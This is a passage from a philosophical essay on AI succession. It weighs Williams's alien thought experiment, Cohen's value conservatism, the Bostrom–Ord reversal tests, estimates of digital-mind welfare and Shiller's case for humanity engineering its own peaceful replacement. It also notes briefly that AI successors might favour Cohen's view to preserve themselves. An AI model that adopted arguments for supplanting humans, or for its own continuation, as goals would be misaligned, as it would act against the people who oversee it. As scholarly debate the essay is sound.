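Williams admits that the question would change if humans met creatures who could argue with them. With animals, he says, the only question is how we should treat them, because they can't ask us to justify ourselves. If intelligent aliens landed, anyone who thought this was still the only question would have badly underestimated the problem.

Williams imagines several kinds of alien visitor. Hostile ones are an easy case, because we would defend ourselves. A second group is kind but unforgettably disgusting to look at, and wants to live closely with us. A third is reasonable, good-looking and better than humans at running peaceful societies. These aliens have found that too much attachment to one's own species or culture causes trouble, so they propose to rid us painlessly of our prejudices and some of our peculiarities. Finally, Williams supposes that fair-minded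 and far-sighted aliens might conclude that this part of the universe will never improve until humans are gone.

Williams expects people to divide into collaborators and resisters, with utilitarians among the collaborators. The resisters would appeal to loyalty to their species. He thinks this is an ethical idea people already have, and that it explains why they give humans special consideration now. We rarely need to spell it out, because no other creature on earth can appeal to its own species in reply. Collaborators who accept only principles that any rational being could share might have to agree to their own removal. If they hesitated, they couldn't be sure their hesitation wasn't just another selfish prejudice. Williams says the only question left at this point is "Which side are you on?"

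The last group of aliens resemble AI successors that share our values, except that the aliens arrive uninvited, whereas humans would have to build the successors. This difference helps the resisters, because people who would feel bound to negotiate with aliens already in orbit would have no obligation to invite them.

### Singer and Savulescu reply

Singer answered Williams in 2009. *A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau, 2016) quotes the reply and defends Williams against it. Singer thinks it is far-fetched to suppose that a fair and well-informed judge would ever find it necessary to remove humanity. But if that were the only way to prevent much greater injustice and misery, he says, we should reject our tribal instincts and answer, "I'm on the side that does what is right."

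The answer is consistent and has some appeal. But a German in 1940 who asked only which side he was on would have asked the wrong question. Williams would say that people can judge a war by standards they already have, without taking a standpoint outside human life. That is true, but a person using those standards might still conclude that her own side was in the wrong. Williams needs to show that such a conclusion could never justify removing humanity. His story about the aliens makes us feel strongly that it couldn't, but it offers no further argument.

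Singer also objects that Williams's ideal observer notices only suffering, and that an observer who counted happiness as well might find the world worth keeping. Grau replies that anyone who felt all that suffering would be in torment, and that sharing the world's pleasures would be little consolation. This is a good point about feeling, but an observer may not need to feel suffering and happiness to weigh them, just as a judge can weigh two people's injuries fairly without feeling either.

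The bioethicist Julian Savulescu wrote a longer reply to Williams in 2010, "The Human Prejudice and the Moral Status of Enhanced Beings". *In Defense of the ‘Human Prejudice’* (Patrone 2013) explains that people who favour genetic enhancement tend to dismiss bioconservative arguments as prejudice because they think species is morally irrelevant. Savulescu says that being human is just a matter of chromosomes, or of which creatures can breed with each other, and that neither matters in itself. He denies that reasons come from what we happen to care about. If they did, he argues, parents who didn't care about their children would have no reason to care about them. Grau answers that Williams allowed for reasons people would see if they thought more carefully, so uncaring parents might have a reason they hadn't yet noticed.

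Savulescu says that self-interest might justify resisting aliens who want to kill us for the sake of a better world. Grau points out that this changes the subject, because Williams had asked whether resistance could be morally right. Savulescu also concedes that, on one version of his view, cleverer people have more of a right to live. This should worry successionists who think that superior minds deserve our place, because the same standard would rank some humans above others.

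### The racist's version of the argument

A racist could borrow Williams's words and say that white people are more important to him. Williams observed that racists usually justify themselves with false claims, such as claims about intelligence. This doesn't answer the objection, because, as Savulescu says, a racist could drop those claims and simply say "he's white". Grau replies that Williams was describing how these prejudices work in practice. Williams himself admitted that this difference between racism and the preference for humans doesn't prove the preference innocent.

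A victim of racism can ask why she should count for less, and she couldn't be expected to accept "you aren't important to us" as an answer. An AI successor that shared our values could ask the same question, whereas a pig can't. Williams's defence of preferring humans is therefore weaker against an artificial mind than against the animals Singer was writing about.

Williams's other comparison is more helpful. He likens the resisters to a people, such as the Basques, defending their identity against a group that wants to dominate or absorb them. Many of us sympathise with a small nation in this position, and would stop if it denied its own minorities the vote. The loyalty might be the same in both cases, but the second is wrong because of what the nation does to other people. So whether a preference for humans resembles racism depends partly on what humans do because of it.

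### Diamond and Kagan on being human

Savulescu imagines discovering that half of the people around us are made of silicon, not carbon. We probably wouldn't mind much, and he infers that species doesn't matter to us. Grau replies that "human being" in the moral sense is an everyday idea, not a biological term. People had this idea long before they knew about genes, and it would include the silicon people.

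This is a good answer to the charge that species is arbitrary, but it is awkward for a bioconservative. If silicon people who had grown up, married and worked beside us would count as human, then counting as human doesn't require a biological human body. An artificial mind that shared enough of our life might count too.

The American philosopher Cora Diamond developed this everyday idea in "Eating Meat and Eating People" (1978). She observed that we don't eat our dead, even when they died in accidents and their flesh would be fine to eat. Singer's principle can't easily explain this, because a corpse has no interests. Diamond argues that not being something to eat is part of what we mean by a person. In her view, we learn what human beings are by giving them names, sitting at table with them and going to their funerals, rather than by discovering that they are intelligent and concluding that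 we shouldn't eat them.

For Diamond, then, being human is a moral relation between people, not a quality that somebody might lack. A woman with severe brain damage doesn't have to pass a test of rationality to belong. But Diamond didn't think this relation excludes nonhumans. She also wrote about seeing an animal as a fellow creature, as Walter de la Mare does in a poem about a titmouse, and she believed that people who see animals this way have reason not to eat them. If a person can feel such fellowship with a bird, nothing in her argument rules out feeling it with a machine that worries about its friends.

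Shelly Kagan, a philosopher at Yale, doubts that speciesism is a simple prejudice. In "What's Wrong with Speciesism?" (2016), he argues that someone may believe, after careful thought, that human interests count for more. They may be unable to prove this, but Peter Singer can't prove that suffering matters either, and at some point both have to rely on what seems right to them.

Kagan doesn't think that most people are speciesists, though. They would find it just as wrong to kill Superman, who comes from another planet, as to kill a human. He suggests that they care about persons, meaning rational, self-aware beings, and give some weight to beings that could have been persons. A baby born with brain damage so severe that she will never reason could have been a person, but a mouse couldn't. This view, which Kagan calls modal personism, would explain why people favour the baby over a cleverer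 animal even if they don't treat species as important in itself. It wouldn't justify favouring humans over an AI successor that shares our values, because the successor, like Superman, is already a person.

### Would you swap your family for better people?

Nina Panickssery, an AI researcher, defends the preference for humans without claiming that humans are better. In her 2025 essay "Why I am not a successionist", she accepts that a definition of value that required biological humans would be hard to justify. She opposes succession because she prefers her own kind, as she prefers her own family. She wouldn't swap her relatives for random people with similar traits, and she certainly wouldn't have them killed or sterilised to make room for smarter, kinder and happier people. She complains that successionists deny this preference altogether.

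Killing and sterilising people is wrong anyway, so the comparison is more useful if it involves neither. Suppose a couple could either have a child of their own or help another family have a cleverer and happier one. Most people think the couple may have their own child without having to show that it will be the better one. If humanity is like a family, humans don't have to prove that their descendants will be better than AIs.

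Panickssery says biology gave her this preference, though that alone doesn't show it is a good one. She would accept enormous changes in humanity, so long as each generation came from the last and endorsed the next. She contrasts the evolution of humans from apes with a story in which chimpanzees raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over. She might even accept descendants who had lived and evolved as perfectly accurate computer simulations of her family. So she is defending a line of descent rather than human nature as bioconservatives understand it.

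A family is usually more than a line of descent. A man loves his sister because they shared a bedroom as children and buried their father together. If he learned that the hospital had sent his parents home with the wrong baby, he would still think of her as his sister. A farmer in Peru and a dentist in Norway have common ancestors but no such shared history.

If shared history justifies partiality, some AIs might qualify before many humans do. A widow who has talked to the same artificial companion every evening for ten years has more history with it than with nearly any human. If common descent justifies partiality, a racist could say that he was only favouring closer relatives, since people whose ancestors lived in the same region are often more closely related.

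A defender of Panickssery could compare humanity with a nation instead. Most citizens never meet, yet many people think they may favour one another because they live under the same laws and have built things together. Humans have also worked together, for example to eradicate smallpox. This is a better comparison than the family, but nations admit immigrants, and AIs that had worked beside humans for a century might reasonably ask to be admitted too.

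Neither comparison fits a peaceful succession very well. The humans who would be missing haven't been born, so nobody has any history with them. Wanting them to exist is more like wanting grandchildren than like loving a sister. A person may also want to keep humanity simply because it already exists, but that isn't loyalty to any particular people.

### What partiality permits

If loyalty to humanity is legitimate, it gives humans an agent-relative reason to favour humans, and artificial minds would have the same kind of reason to favour their own. When Williams asks which side we are on, a machine would be as justified as a human in answering "ours".

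Sharing our values might not change this. If a successor learned from us to stand by its own kind, it would stand by other AIs.

Partiality also doesn't show that human nature is worth more than any other kind, just as a father who saves his own son first needn't think the boy is worth more than other children. If a mortal body or an unchosen birth is good in itself, as some people think, an outsider could recognise that too. But an outsider might accept everything Panickssery says about loyalty and still see no reason to regret the loss of either.

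There are limits to what people may do for those they favour. A father may pay for his son's piano lessons even when the money would do more good elsewhere. But he may not push another child off a raft to make room for his son, or claim that her drowning doesn't matter. Similarly, a human might rescue a human before a value-sharing successor, prefer human company, or want public money spent on schools for children rather than on building more AIs. She could do all this and still believe that the successor's pain was as real as her own. Loyalty wouldn't entitle her to torment or enslave it, or to deny that it had any moral status.

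Some jobs also require people to set their loyalties aside. A surgeon shouldn't move his son to the top of the waiting list for a kidney, and a judge who always ruled for humans against AIs would be corrupt. Governments are a mixed case, since people expect them to favour their own citizens but treat those citizens alike. If AIs ever became citizens, a government could no longer favour humans over them just because they are human.

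Once AI successors existed, they would need energy and somewhere to live, and they could object if humans kept everything. Williams thought that if humans and aliens were too different to share a life, the best they could do might be to agree not to attack each other and to live apart. Loyalty to humanity could justify insisting on a fair share under such an agreement, but not taking the aliens' share as well.

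Loyalty can also create duties. A mother who gave her daughter's school place to a cleverer child would have let her daughter down, and people alive today could say the same of leaders who handed the world to machines without asking them. It is less clear who could complain if everybody freely agreed to have no more children.

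## Should humanity be kept even if something better could replace it?

If everybody freely agreed to have no more children, nobody would be wronged, but something valuable might still disappear. When a monastery closes because no novices have come for thirty years, the last monks have done nothing wrong. A visitor with no ties to the place can still be sorry, even if he thinks there are better monasteries and the building would be more useful as a hospital. The philosopher G. A. Cohen thought people have a reason to keep existing valuable things, even when they could replace them with something better.

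### Cohen's conservatism

Cohen's *Rescuing conservatism* (2011), published after his death, defends "a bias in favour of retaining what is of value", even when something of greater value could take its place. Cohen was arguing against people who treat things as mere carriers of value. A utilitarian, for example, has no objection in principle to replacing one happy person with a slightly happier one. Cohen was a socialist who spent much of his career defending equality, and McPherson's *Existential Conservatism* uses him as an example of someone who appreciates the world as he finds it without being politically conservative.

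Cohen distinguished two ways of valuing a thing beyond the amount of value it has. *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, 2013) illustrates them with Michelangelo's David and a wedding dress. The David is valuable no matter who looks at it, and Cohen thought we should cherish that very statue. He called this particular value. The dress may be ordinary, but the bride keeps it because she was married in it, and Cohen called this personal value.

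He thought human beings have both. They are creatures with a certain kind of value, and we have an additional reason to preserve them because "they are us". This additional reason is close to Williams's loyalty to humanity, and gives an outsider no reason to care. The appeal to particular value is more ambitious, because anyone who can recognise a valuable thing, including an artificial mind, has a reason to preserve it.

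Suppose a museum owns a painting worth 10, and an artist could make one worth 12, but only by dissolving the old one for a pigment that nobody can get any more. Someone who only wants to maximize value would agree. Cohen would refuse, because he favored keeping valuable things that already exist. He didn't think this bias was absolute, though. If the new painting were worth 50, he might accept the loss of the old one while still thinking there was something to mourn. He also held that justice always comes before conservation.

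In *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of a collection of Cohen's essays, Bader (2013) turns this into a rule that we should replace something only if the gain exceeds the extra value the thing has as an existing particular. If that extra value is 5, a gain of 2 isn't enough to justify replacement, but 40 is. Bader adds that we need to know how to calculate the extra value, and whether it grows with the worth of the thing.

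He also finds a deeper problem in that the new painting, once made, will exist too and so have an extra 5 of its own. Before the exchange, the museum would be giving up 15 (the old painting's 10 plus its extra 5) to get 12. Afterwards, it has 17 instead of 15. The curators should therefore dread the exchange and then be pleased that it happened. The order of exchanges also matters. If the artist could make a painting worth 16, the museum should accept it, since the gain of 6 is more than the extra 5 it would lose. But if the museum mistakenly accepts the painting worth 12 first, exchanging that for the one worth 16 would gain only 4, so it should keep the one worth 12.

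Bader concludes that it is a mistake to treat existence as a bonus added to a thing's value. He thinks it more promising to say that existing things have a status that people must respect. This seems right about the cases that make Cohen's view attractive. A mother who won't exchange her son for a cleverer boy isn't giving her son extra value because he already exists.

Perhaps a shared history matters more in these cases than bare existence. Pugh and his colleagues imagine that Michelangelo has just finished a statue of Eve and sees at once how to make a better one from the same material. Most people would mind losing the first Eve much less than losing the David, with which we share a long history. *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* similarly argues that somebody who wants to maximise value could count historical significance as part of a thing's value, and so explain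 many of Cohen's examples without his bias towards existing value.

Another explanation, from Quigley's *Conservatism and Justified Attachment* (2024), is that people become attached to the things that make up their lives and that breaking those attachments is painful.

All of these accounts give people today a reason to keep humanity, which has a long history and billions of people attached to it. They would differ if humanity peacefully dwindled away. A reason that depends on attachment weakens as people stop minding the loss, and disappears when the last person who minded dies, unless the successors have become attached to us. But if humanity has particular value, it would be worth keeping even if nobody minded losing it.

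### Applying the idea to humanity

Cohen's principle contradicts one step in the successionist's argument, the claim that nothing is lost when a better carrier of value replaces a worse one. If Cohen is right, something is lost even when the replacement is better in every way and the exchange is justified.

The principle also avoids a familiar problem for bioconservatives, which is explaining why traits produced by blind selection deserve respect. As Pugh and colleagues note, on Cohen's view human nature matters because it is the valuable nature that actually exists, and a different one would have mattered in the same way if we had it instead. Cohen didn't even want to remove all our faults, because he thought some of them, such as envy, are part of what makes human beings the particular creatures we cherish.

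Cohen said little about human extinction, but Johann Frick applied a similar idea to it in *On the survival of humanity* (2017). Frick compared two reasons for humanity to survive. One is that more happy lives would be better, and the other is that humanity itself has final value, as great works of art do. Mogensen's *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* explains why people look for a reason extinction would be bad beyond the deaths it involves. Billions of people will die even if humanity never goes extinct, and the main difference is that others will survive them.

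Frick's second answer has an advantage over counting lives. If each happy life adds value, people seem to have a reason to keep having more children as long as those children would be happy. Someone who loves Gothic cathedrals wants the existing ones to stand but needn't want a thousand more. Similarly, a person can want humanity to continue without wanting as many people as possible. She also has no reason to accept a larger number of artificial minds in exchange for humanity.

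Not everyone accepts that extinction involves a further loss of this kind. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, calls the opposing position an equivalence view, on which extinction is bad only if it comes about in a bad way, for instance through violence. People who hold this view would not object to a peaceful succession.

It also matters why humanity has final value. Frick mentions capacities such as language, moral thought, art and science, all of which carry on in the value-sharing successor. If we value humanity for them, it isn't obvious that replacing us would lose anything. So Frick also needs Cohen's idea that we should cherish the particular species in which these capacities arose.

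### Scheffler on the people who come after us

Samuel Scheffler argued that people depend on future generations more than they realise. He asked readers to imagine living a normal lifespan, with an asteroid due to destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. He also used the plot of P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which nobody can have children any more. No one dies early in the second story, yet Scheffler expected people to lose heart. A researcher might see no point in working on a cancer treatment that would take fifty years to develop, and even reading or good food might seem less worthwhile.

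In Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife*, Scheffler concludes that humanity's survival matters to us more than we tend to suppose, and our own survival matters less. Most of us manage to care about our work even though we know we are going to die, but he thinks the imminent disappearance of humanity would threaten our ability to care about anything. In *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018), he argued that people's reasons to want humanity to last come largely from what they already love and value, because anyone who values a thing normally wants it to continue.

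Scheffler is predicting how people would feel, and he doesn't claim to have tested the prediction. Even if he is right, his view could be compatible with accepting a good successor. A historian who expects artificial minds to read her book and argue with it may find her work as worthwhile as ever. The woman who has spent years collecting lullabies would be worse off, and so would the cancer researcher, since the successors wouldn't get cancer. How much people lost would depend on how many of their projects required human bodies.

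The philosopher Toby Handfield also thinks the most important reasons to prolong the species come from the attachments and projects of the last few generations. He considers these reasons partial. He allows that there may also be impartial reasons, but he expects those eventually to favour extinction, so our descendants may have to choose between the two kinds of reason. Frick and Cohen would reply that humanity's value gives any observer a reason to want humanity to last.

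### Jonas's duty that there be people

In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, Hans Jonas argues for a stricter duty to keep human life going. He thought the duty was simply that there should be human beings. People didn't owe it to their descendants, because people who don't exist have no right to be born. He also thought that humanity has no right to end itself, even by agreement, though a person may risk their own life.

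Jonas's main example of responsibility is a newborn baby. An adult who finds one abandoned on a doorstep doesn't need a theory to know that she should pick it up, because its helplessness is reason enough. Jonas thought humans were the only beings who could recognise such demands and answer for what they did. If they disappeared, nobody would be left who could be responsible for anything, so he concluded that their first responsibility is to make sure there is always somebody who can be.

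This is a good reason not to leave the Earth to machines that have no sense of responsibility. But a successor that shared our values would pick up the baby too. If responsibility is what must continue, and the successor has it, Jonas's argument no longer requires humans. He could insist that only a living body can really be responsible, which returns him to his theory of metabolism. Otherwise, he would have to give some other reason for keeping human beings.

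### The reversal tests

A sceptic may suspect that all these philosophers want to keep humanity only because they are used to it. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a survey of electricity customers in California, some of whom had much more reliable power than others. Researchers offered both groups the same six combinations of price and reliability. About 60 per cent of the customers with reliable power chose to keep it, and only 6 per cent chose the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. In the other group, 58 per cent chose to keep their unreliable service and 6 per cent chose the reliable one.

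Bostrom and Ord designed a test to detect this kind of bias in arguments about human enhancement. Applied to lifespan, it goes like this:

1. Ask someone who opposes longer lives whether the results of lengthening them would be bad overall. She says yes.
2. Ask whether the results of shortening them would be bad overall. She says yes again.
3. Point out that she is now committed to thinking that the present lifespan is better than anything slightly longer or slightly shorter.
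4. Ask her why. A lifespan could have many different lengths, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if ours happened to be one of the best.
5. If she has no good answer, suspect that she prefers the present length because she is used to it.

Kass's bioethics council came close to applying this test in *Beyond Therapy*. Its members worried about much longer lives, then asked whether lifespans had already increased too much. They said they would not want to shorten lives again, but denied that the present average lifespan was ideal. Bostrom and Ord complain that the council then dropped the subject.

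The same question arises for other human limits. Most bioconservatives wouldn't want people to catch more diseases, stay helpless for longer as children, or forget more of what they learn, so they need to explain why the present amount of limitation is right. If evolution has already found the best balance, as they might answer, it did so for conditions that no longer exist. They might also say that change is risky, or that schools, careers and pensions are designed for lives of roughly the present length. Bostrom and Ord accept that such reasons can sometimes be enough, but point out that people would have to adjust only once, while the benefit could last for ever. They also allow that Sandel may pass the test, because he seems to want parents to have less control over their children than they have now.

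They designed a second test, the double reversal test, to take account of risks and the costs of change.

1. A poison gets into the water supply and will slightly damage everyone's brain. Doctors have a safe gene therapy that would permanently raise intelligence by just enough to make up for it. Nearly everybody would want them to use it.
2. Years later the poison is about to disappear. People will recover from the damage but keep the benefit of the therapy, so they will become cleverer than they ever were.
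3. Should somebody put more poison in the water to prevent this? That seems absurd.
4. But if it is good to let people end up cleverer in this way, it would probably have been good to give them the therapy even if there had never been any poison.

Bostrom and Ord suggest asking the same question about lifespan. If a treatment for ageing had offset the harm from a pollutant, and people would now live longer because the pollutant was disappearing, hardly anyone would recommend heavy smoking to keep lifespans unchanged.

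Both tests are about raising or lowering a quantity. Replacing humanity with artificial minds is a different kind of change, with no obvious opposite. Bostrom and Ord say in a footnote that their test is less conclusive for very large changes, because a wide range of possibilities is more likely to contain a best point. So a person might fail the test on lifespan and still have a reasonable objection to AI succession.

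### Can it be rational to prefer what exists?

Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, uses Cohen's principle to answer the first test. Suppose a woman opposes both raising and lowering human intelligence. She can say that either change would damage something valuable that already exists, such as our way of life, and that this is a reason against both, even if she doesn't believe the present level is best. Nebel calls this a partial rescue, because the benefits of a change may still outweigh the damage.

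He gives the example of the biblical Job, whose children die and who later has ten more. Job has no reason to think the exchange fair, even if the new children are just as good as the old. But once he has them, he shouldn't want to exchange them for anyone else either. Nebel argues that this is consistent, because Job is in a different position after the new children are born. This also makes Bader's result about the paintings look less odd. A couple who had waited another month to conceive would have had a different child, and would now be just as unwilling to exchange that one.

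Nebel doesn't claim to have proved Cohen right, and he doesn't defend every preference for what exists. He imagines a genie who could make everyone in Britain drive on the right, without accidents or expense. Many people would see no reason to refuse, because driving on the left isn't valuable in itself.

A bioconservative therefore has to show that what she wants to keep is valuable for its own sake, like a child, rather than only for what it does, like a traffic rule. The exact length of a human life seems more like the traffic rule. The double reversal test supports this, because anyone who thought the present level of intelligence was itself precious would have at least some reason to poison the water supply to keep intelligence from rising. It is more plausible that humanity as a whole is worth cherishing, but then the principle gives us only a weak reason to preserve most of our individual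 limits.

### Whatever came first

Cohen's principle would have favoured a different species if that species had existed instead of us. Bostrom and Ord imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, small-brained human relatives who lived in Africa millions of years ago, debating whether to become as intelligent as modern humans. They couldn't have foreseen music, novels or jokes. If a conservative among them had argued for refusing because their way of life was valuable and already existed, Cohen would have had to accept that as a reason.

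Cohen could add that it wasn't a sufficient reason, since the gains were enormous. Most of us would agree, though we aren't neutral. But a successionist can then say that we are in the tribe's position and, like the tribe, can't foresee what better minds would enjoy. Cohen can't reply that humans are special in a way that *Australopithecus* wasn't, because part of his principle's appeal was that it didn't need such a claim.

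Cohen can distinguish changing from being replaced. He was a fellow of All Souls, an old Oxford college, and wanted it to keep its identity without staying exactly the same. Pugh and his colleagues note that the college has survived the moves from quills to typewriters to computers, changes of a kind they call organic, whereas turning its chapel into a gym would threaten its identity. The improvements they discuss in human intelligence and peacefulness happened over generations, and few people regret them.

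Being slow doesn't make a change organic, though. A glass tower in the middle of the college's main quadrangle would be just as out of place if it took fifty years to build. Cohen also described a man gradually replacing his flesh, including parts of his brain, with perfect artificial substitutes, and called the scene ghastly. So a succession that took five centuries could still be the kind of replacement he opposed.

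Pugh and his colleagues conclude that the principle gives no general objection to enhancement, because a person can love something and hope it will change. Their example is a husband who takes a drug to reduce his envy and save his marriage. Longer lives might even preserve what we value. But they think love is incompatible with wanting a replacement. If that is right, Cohen's view is a much better argument against AI succession than against the drugs and genetic changes that bioconservatives have usually worried about.

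### The successors' claim to be kept

Cohen's principle doesn't rule out making artificial minds, provided that humans continue alongside them. It would then apply to the artificial minds too. If people later regretted building them and wanted the Earth to be purely human again, they would have a reason not to remove the artificial minds, apart from those minds' own interests and rights.

If humanity has particular value, its successors would have the same reason to preserve it. They would also have a reason to preserve themselves. By the successionist's reasoning, they would have to be replaced as soon as somebody designed a better mind, and so would the minds that replaced them. A successor might prefer Cohen's view for that reason alone.

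As Bader points out, Cohen counts future things as "existing" if they will exist whatever we decide. So if artificial successors were bound to replace us, the bias would apply equally to them and to us, and it would give us no reason to regret the change. Richard Sutton has called succession inevitable. If he is right, Cohen's principle can't help the bioconservative. But successors will exist only if people keep deciding to build them.

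### Individuals, species or way of life

It isn't yet clear what people would be conserving. If it is the human beings who now exist, a peaceful succession wouldn't destroy any of them, and the children they might have had don't exist to be conserved. Pugh and his colleagues observe that a principle about existing individuals appears to favour extending their lives over having new generations. Jonas and Kass, who valued the arrival of new people, would have been dismayed by that.

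Another answer is that the species is what should be kept. Cohen's principle clearly applies to it, because it exists now, has a history, and would be ended by succession. But a species can survive in conditions that nobody would cherish. If the successors kept two thousand humans in a comfortable reserve, with no say in anything and no idea of their own past, *Homo sapiens* would survive. Anyone unhappy with this arrangement must want to keep more than the species.

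The paper *'Humanity'* suggests that most people, when pressed, think humanity is more than all the humans now alive. They talk about it almost as if it were a corporate body with its own existence. Frick leaves open what its survival would mean. If humanity is like an orchestra, it can outlive all its current members. An orchestra that dismissed everyone at once and hired strangers would keep only its name, but one that replaced a player or two each year, with the older players teaching the newer ones, would still be the same orchestra a century later.

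That comparison helps the successionist more than the bioconservative. Artificial minds could join human institutions one at a time, learn from the people already there, and gradually replace them as they died. If humanity is the tradition, it might survive without any humans, in which case Cohen would have no objection.

The bioconservative can reply that being human is more like belonging to a way of life in which people are born and nursed, grow up clumsily, and get old. Artificial minds could study and admire that life, but could hardly carry it on without bodies very like ours. Cohen's principle can then apply to this way of life, because it exists, is plausibly valuable, and would end with us. But it continues only if people go on having children. If they all freely decided not to, a reason to cherish human life would be a reason to try to change their minds, but hardly a justification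 for forcing them.

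## Could the value of human nature outweigh the welfare of vast numbers of digital minds?

A way of life can be worth cherishing even if there is a stronger reason to give it up. A town may demolish a medieval bridge that everybody loves because a new one will stop the river flooding ten thousand homes. Similarly, a successionist can grant that human nature has final value but argue that digital minds could live so many good lives that losing it would hardly matter. Digital minds here are minds that run on computer hardware and, for the sake of argument, have welfare.

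### How many minds?

Most of the figures in this debate come from Bostrom. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he estimated how many lives the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, could support. He assumed that it contains about 10 trillion (10¹³) stars and that a human brain performs about 10¹⁷ operations per second or fewer. He also borrowed an estimate that very advanced technology could get 10⁴² computer operations per second from each star's resources. Together, these figures give room for about 10³⁸ minds at once. Every century of delay in settling the supercluster therefore prevents about 10³⁸ possible lives, or 10²⁹ a second. If the inhabitants had to be biological, with ten billion people around each star, there would be room for only 10²³.

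In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom looked beyond the supercluster and added up lives over billions of years, assuming that no other civilisation had settled the stars first. If spacecraft can reach 10²⁰ stars, one in ten has a habitable planet, and a billion people live on each planet for a billion years, that makes 10³⁵ human lives of a century each. Computers powered by the same stars could perform at least 10⁸⁵ operations before the stars burned out. Simulating a hundred-year human life might take 10²⁷ operations, so there could be 10⁵⁸ digital lives. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) repeats both totals and the assumption about other civilisations.

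These are estimates of how many lives there could be, not how many there will be. Newberry (2021) makes this distinction in *How many lives does the future hold?* and gives an expected number of about 10³⁰, after allowing for the chance that humanity never leaves Earth. He says that even a reader who gives humanity a one in 10,000 chance of settling the solar system, and no chance of going further, should expect 10²⁸. Multiplying the inputs he lists for this reader gives only about 10²³, but that is still a trillion times the number of people who have ever lived.

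Newberry also estimates that 1 per cent of the sunlight reaching Earth could run about 140 trillion digital minds at a time. He says he allows 20 watts per mind, roughly what a human brain uses, but his calculation uses 12. At 20 watts the figure would be 85 trillion.

Bostrom used his numbers to argue that utilitarians should mainly try to prevent extinction, not that humanity should be replaced, because cutting the risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. The numbers support succession only if it doesn't matter what kind of mind has the welfare. In that case, filling the supercluster with biological people would waste nearly all of its potential, because his estimate for digital minds is 10¹⁵ times higher.

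### Why each mind might be better off

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) describe nine ways digital minds could get more welfare than humans from the same resources. They call a being that is superhumanly good at this a super-beneficiary. The philosopher Robert Nozick called such a being a "utility monster", a creature that gains so much from other people's sacrifices that utilitarians seem obliged to let it have everything.

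Software is quick to copy, so a digital population could grow as fast as people could build computers. Digital minds would also need little energy to run. Shulman and Bostrom suppose, as an illustration, that the energy one human needs for a month might run ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life. Faster hardware could fit thousands of years of experience into one calendar year.

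Digital lives might also be happier. An animal that stays in a fire for a few moments can lose every chance of reproducing, while no single meal improves its chances nearly as much. Natural selection therefore favored terrible pain more strongly than equally intense pleasure. Engineers could design minds without this imbalance or boredom, and perhaps with pleasures no human brain can feel.

The other ways depend on what welfare consists of. If it consists of getting what one wants, designers could make minds with very strong desires, or with desires that are easy to satisfy, such as a wish for at least fourteen stars to exist. If it includes goods such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, digital minds could have more of those too. Shulman and Bostrom add that it would be a strange coincidence if minds of human size were the most efficient at producing welfare, so minds much smaller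 or larger might do better.

Some of these methods would not work for a successor that shared human values. A mind that was content because there were fourteen stars wouldn't hold values that humans would endorse. A mind that loved its friends would sometimes grieve for them, so its makers could not give it constant bliss. But it could still be fast, cheap to run and easy to copy, so the successionist can still appeal to the enormous number of such minds that could exist.

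*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Shulman and Bostrom seem to confuse two ways digital minds could outweigh humans. One digital mind might gain more from a resource than any human could, or many might outweigh humans collectively even if none gains more than a human would. Copying a mind adds more minds without making any of them better off. Someone might accept that one very large gain can outweigh a human loss and still doubt that many small gains can.

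### Shiller's argument for replacement

Derek Shiller uses the prospect of better lives to argue that humanity should bring about its own extinction. The argument in Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) has six steps:

1. People will be able to make artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way they choose.
2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out human faults such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nobody could satisfy, so artificial minds could have much better lives than ours.
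3. When people can greatly improve the welfare of future generations at comparatively low cost to themselves, they should do so, even if this changes who will exist.
4. Resources are limited, and the land and energy that support humans could support artificial minds with better lives.
5. Humanity could dwindle over several generations, in comfort and with its artificial offspring for company, so the cost to the people alive would be low.
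6. We should therefore engineer our extinction once such minds are possible.

Shiller rules out force and suicide, and he doesn't want to stop anyone from having children. He leaves open whether replacement would be a duty, but he calls it "the good and decent thing for us to do as a species".

He defends the third step by comparing it with a principle most people accept, that we shouldn't enrich ourselves when future generations would lose far more than we gain. Heavy pollution would be wrong even if the people who suffered from it would never have existed otherwise, as in Parfit's non-identity problem. Shiller therefore thinks it must be wrong because we would be choosing a future with less welfare. He sees no good reason to condemn choosing a worse future but deny that we should choose a better one.

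This is a serious argument, but the third step includes only losses "to ourselves". If human nature is valuable for its own sake, its disappearance is a loss even if everybody alive is comfortable with it. Shiller notes that an artificial mind could not, by definition, be a product of undirected nature, but he calls it ad hoc to make being one a chief virtue. He doesn't discuss Cohen's reason for keeping existing valuable things. If either a human way of life or the species has final value, we need to weigh that value against the gain in welfare at the third step.

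He considers the value of diversity, but replies that artificial minds could be more varied than humans. He adds that if the species itself had value, people could keep "a token number of human beings" in small communities and give everything else to artificial minds.

### Four ways of combining the values

Suppose one possible Earth has 10 billion humans over the next century, each with a life worth 1 unit of welfare, and another has 100 trillion digital minds, each with a life worth 2 units. The number of digital minds is close to Newberry's estimates. The humans have 10 billion units of welfare in total and the digital minds have 200 trillion. If only welfare counts, and human nature has no value of its own, 5 billion digital minds are enough to match the humans' total.

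A bioconservative might add a fixed bonus, B, for the existence of human nature. The digital world is then better once

Nw > 10 billion + B.

If B is 1 trillion, a hundred times the welfare of everyone in the human world, the digital world is better once it has more than 505 billion minds. Or she might count human welfare m times as much as digital welfare, so that the digital world is better once

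Nw > m × 10 billion.

If m is 1,000, the break-even number is 5 trillion minds.

A third possibility is that extra welfare adds less and less value, up to a ceiling, C. If X is the total welfare in a world, a simple formula for its value is

C × X ÷ (C + X).

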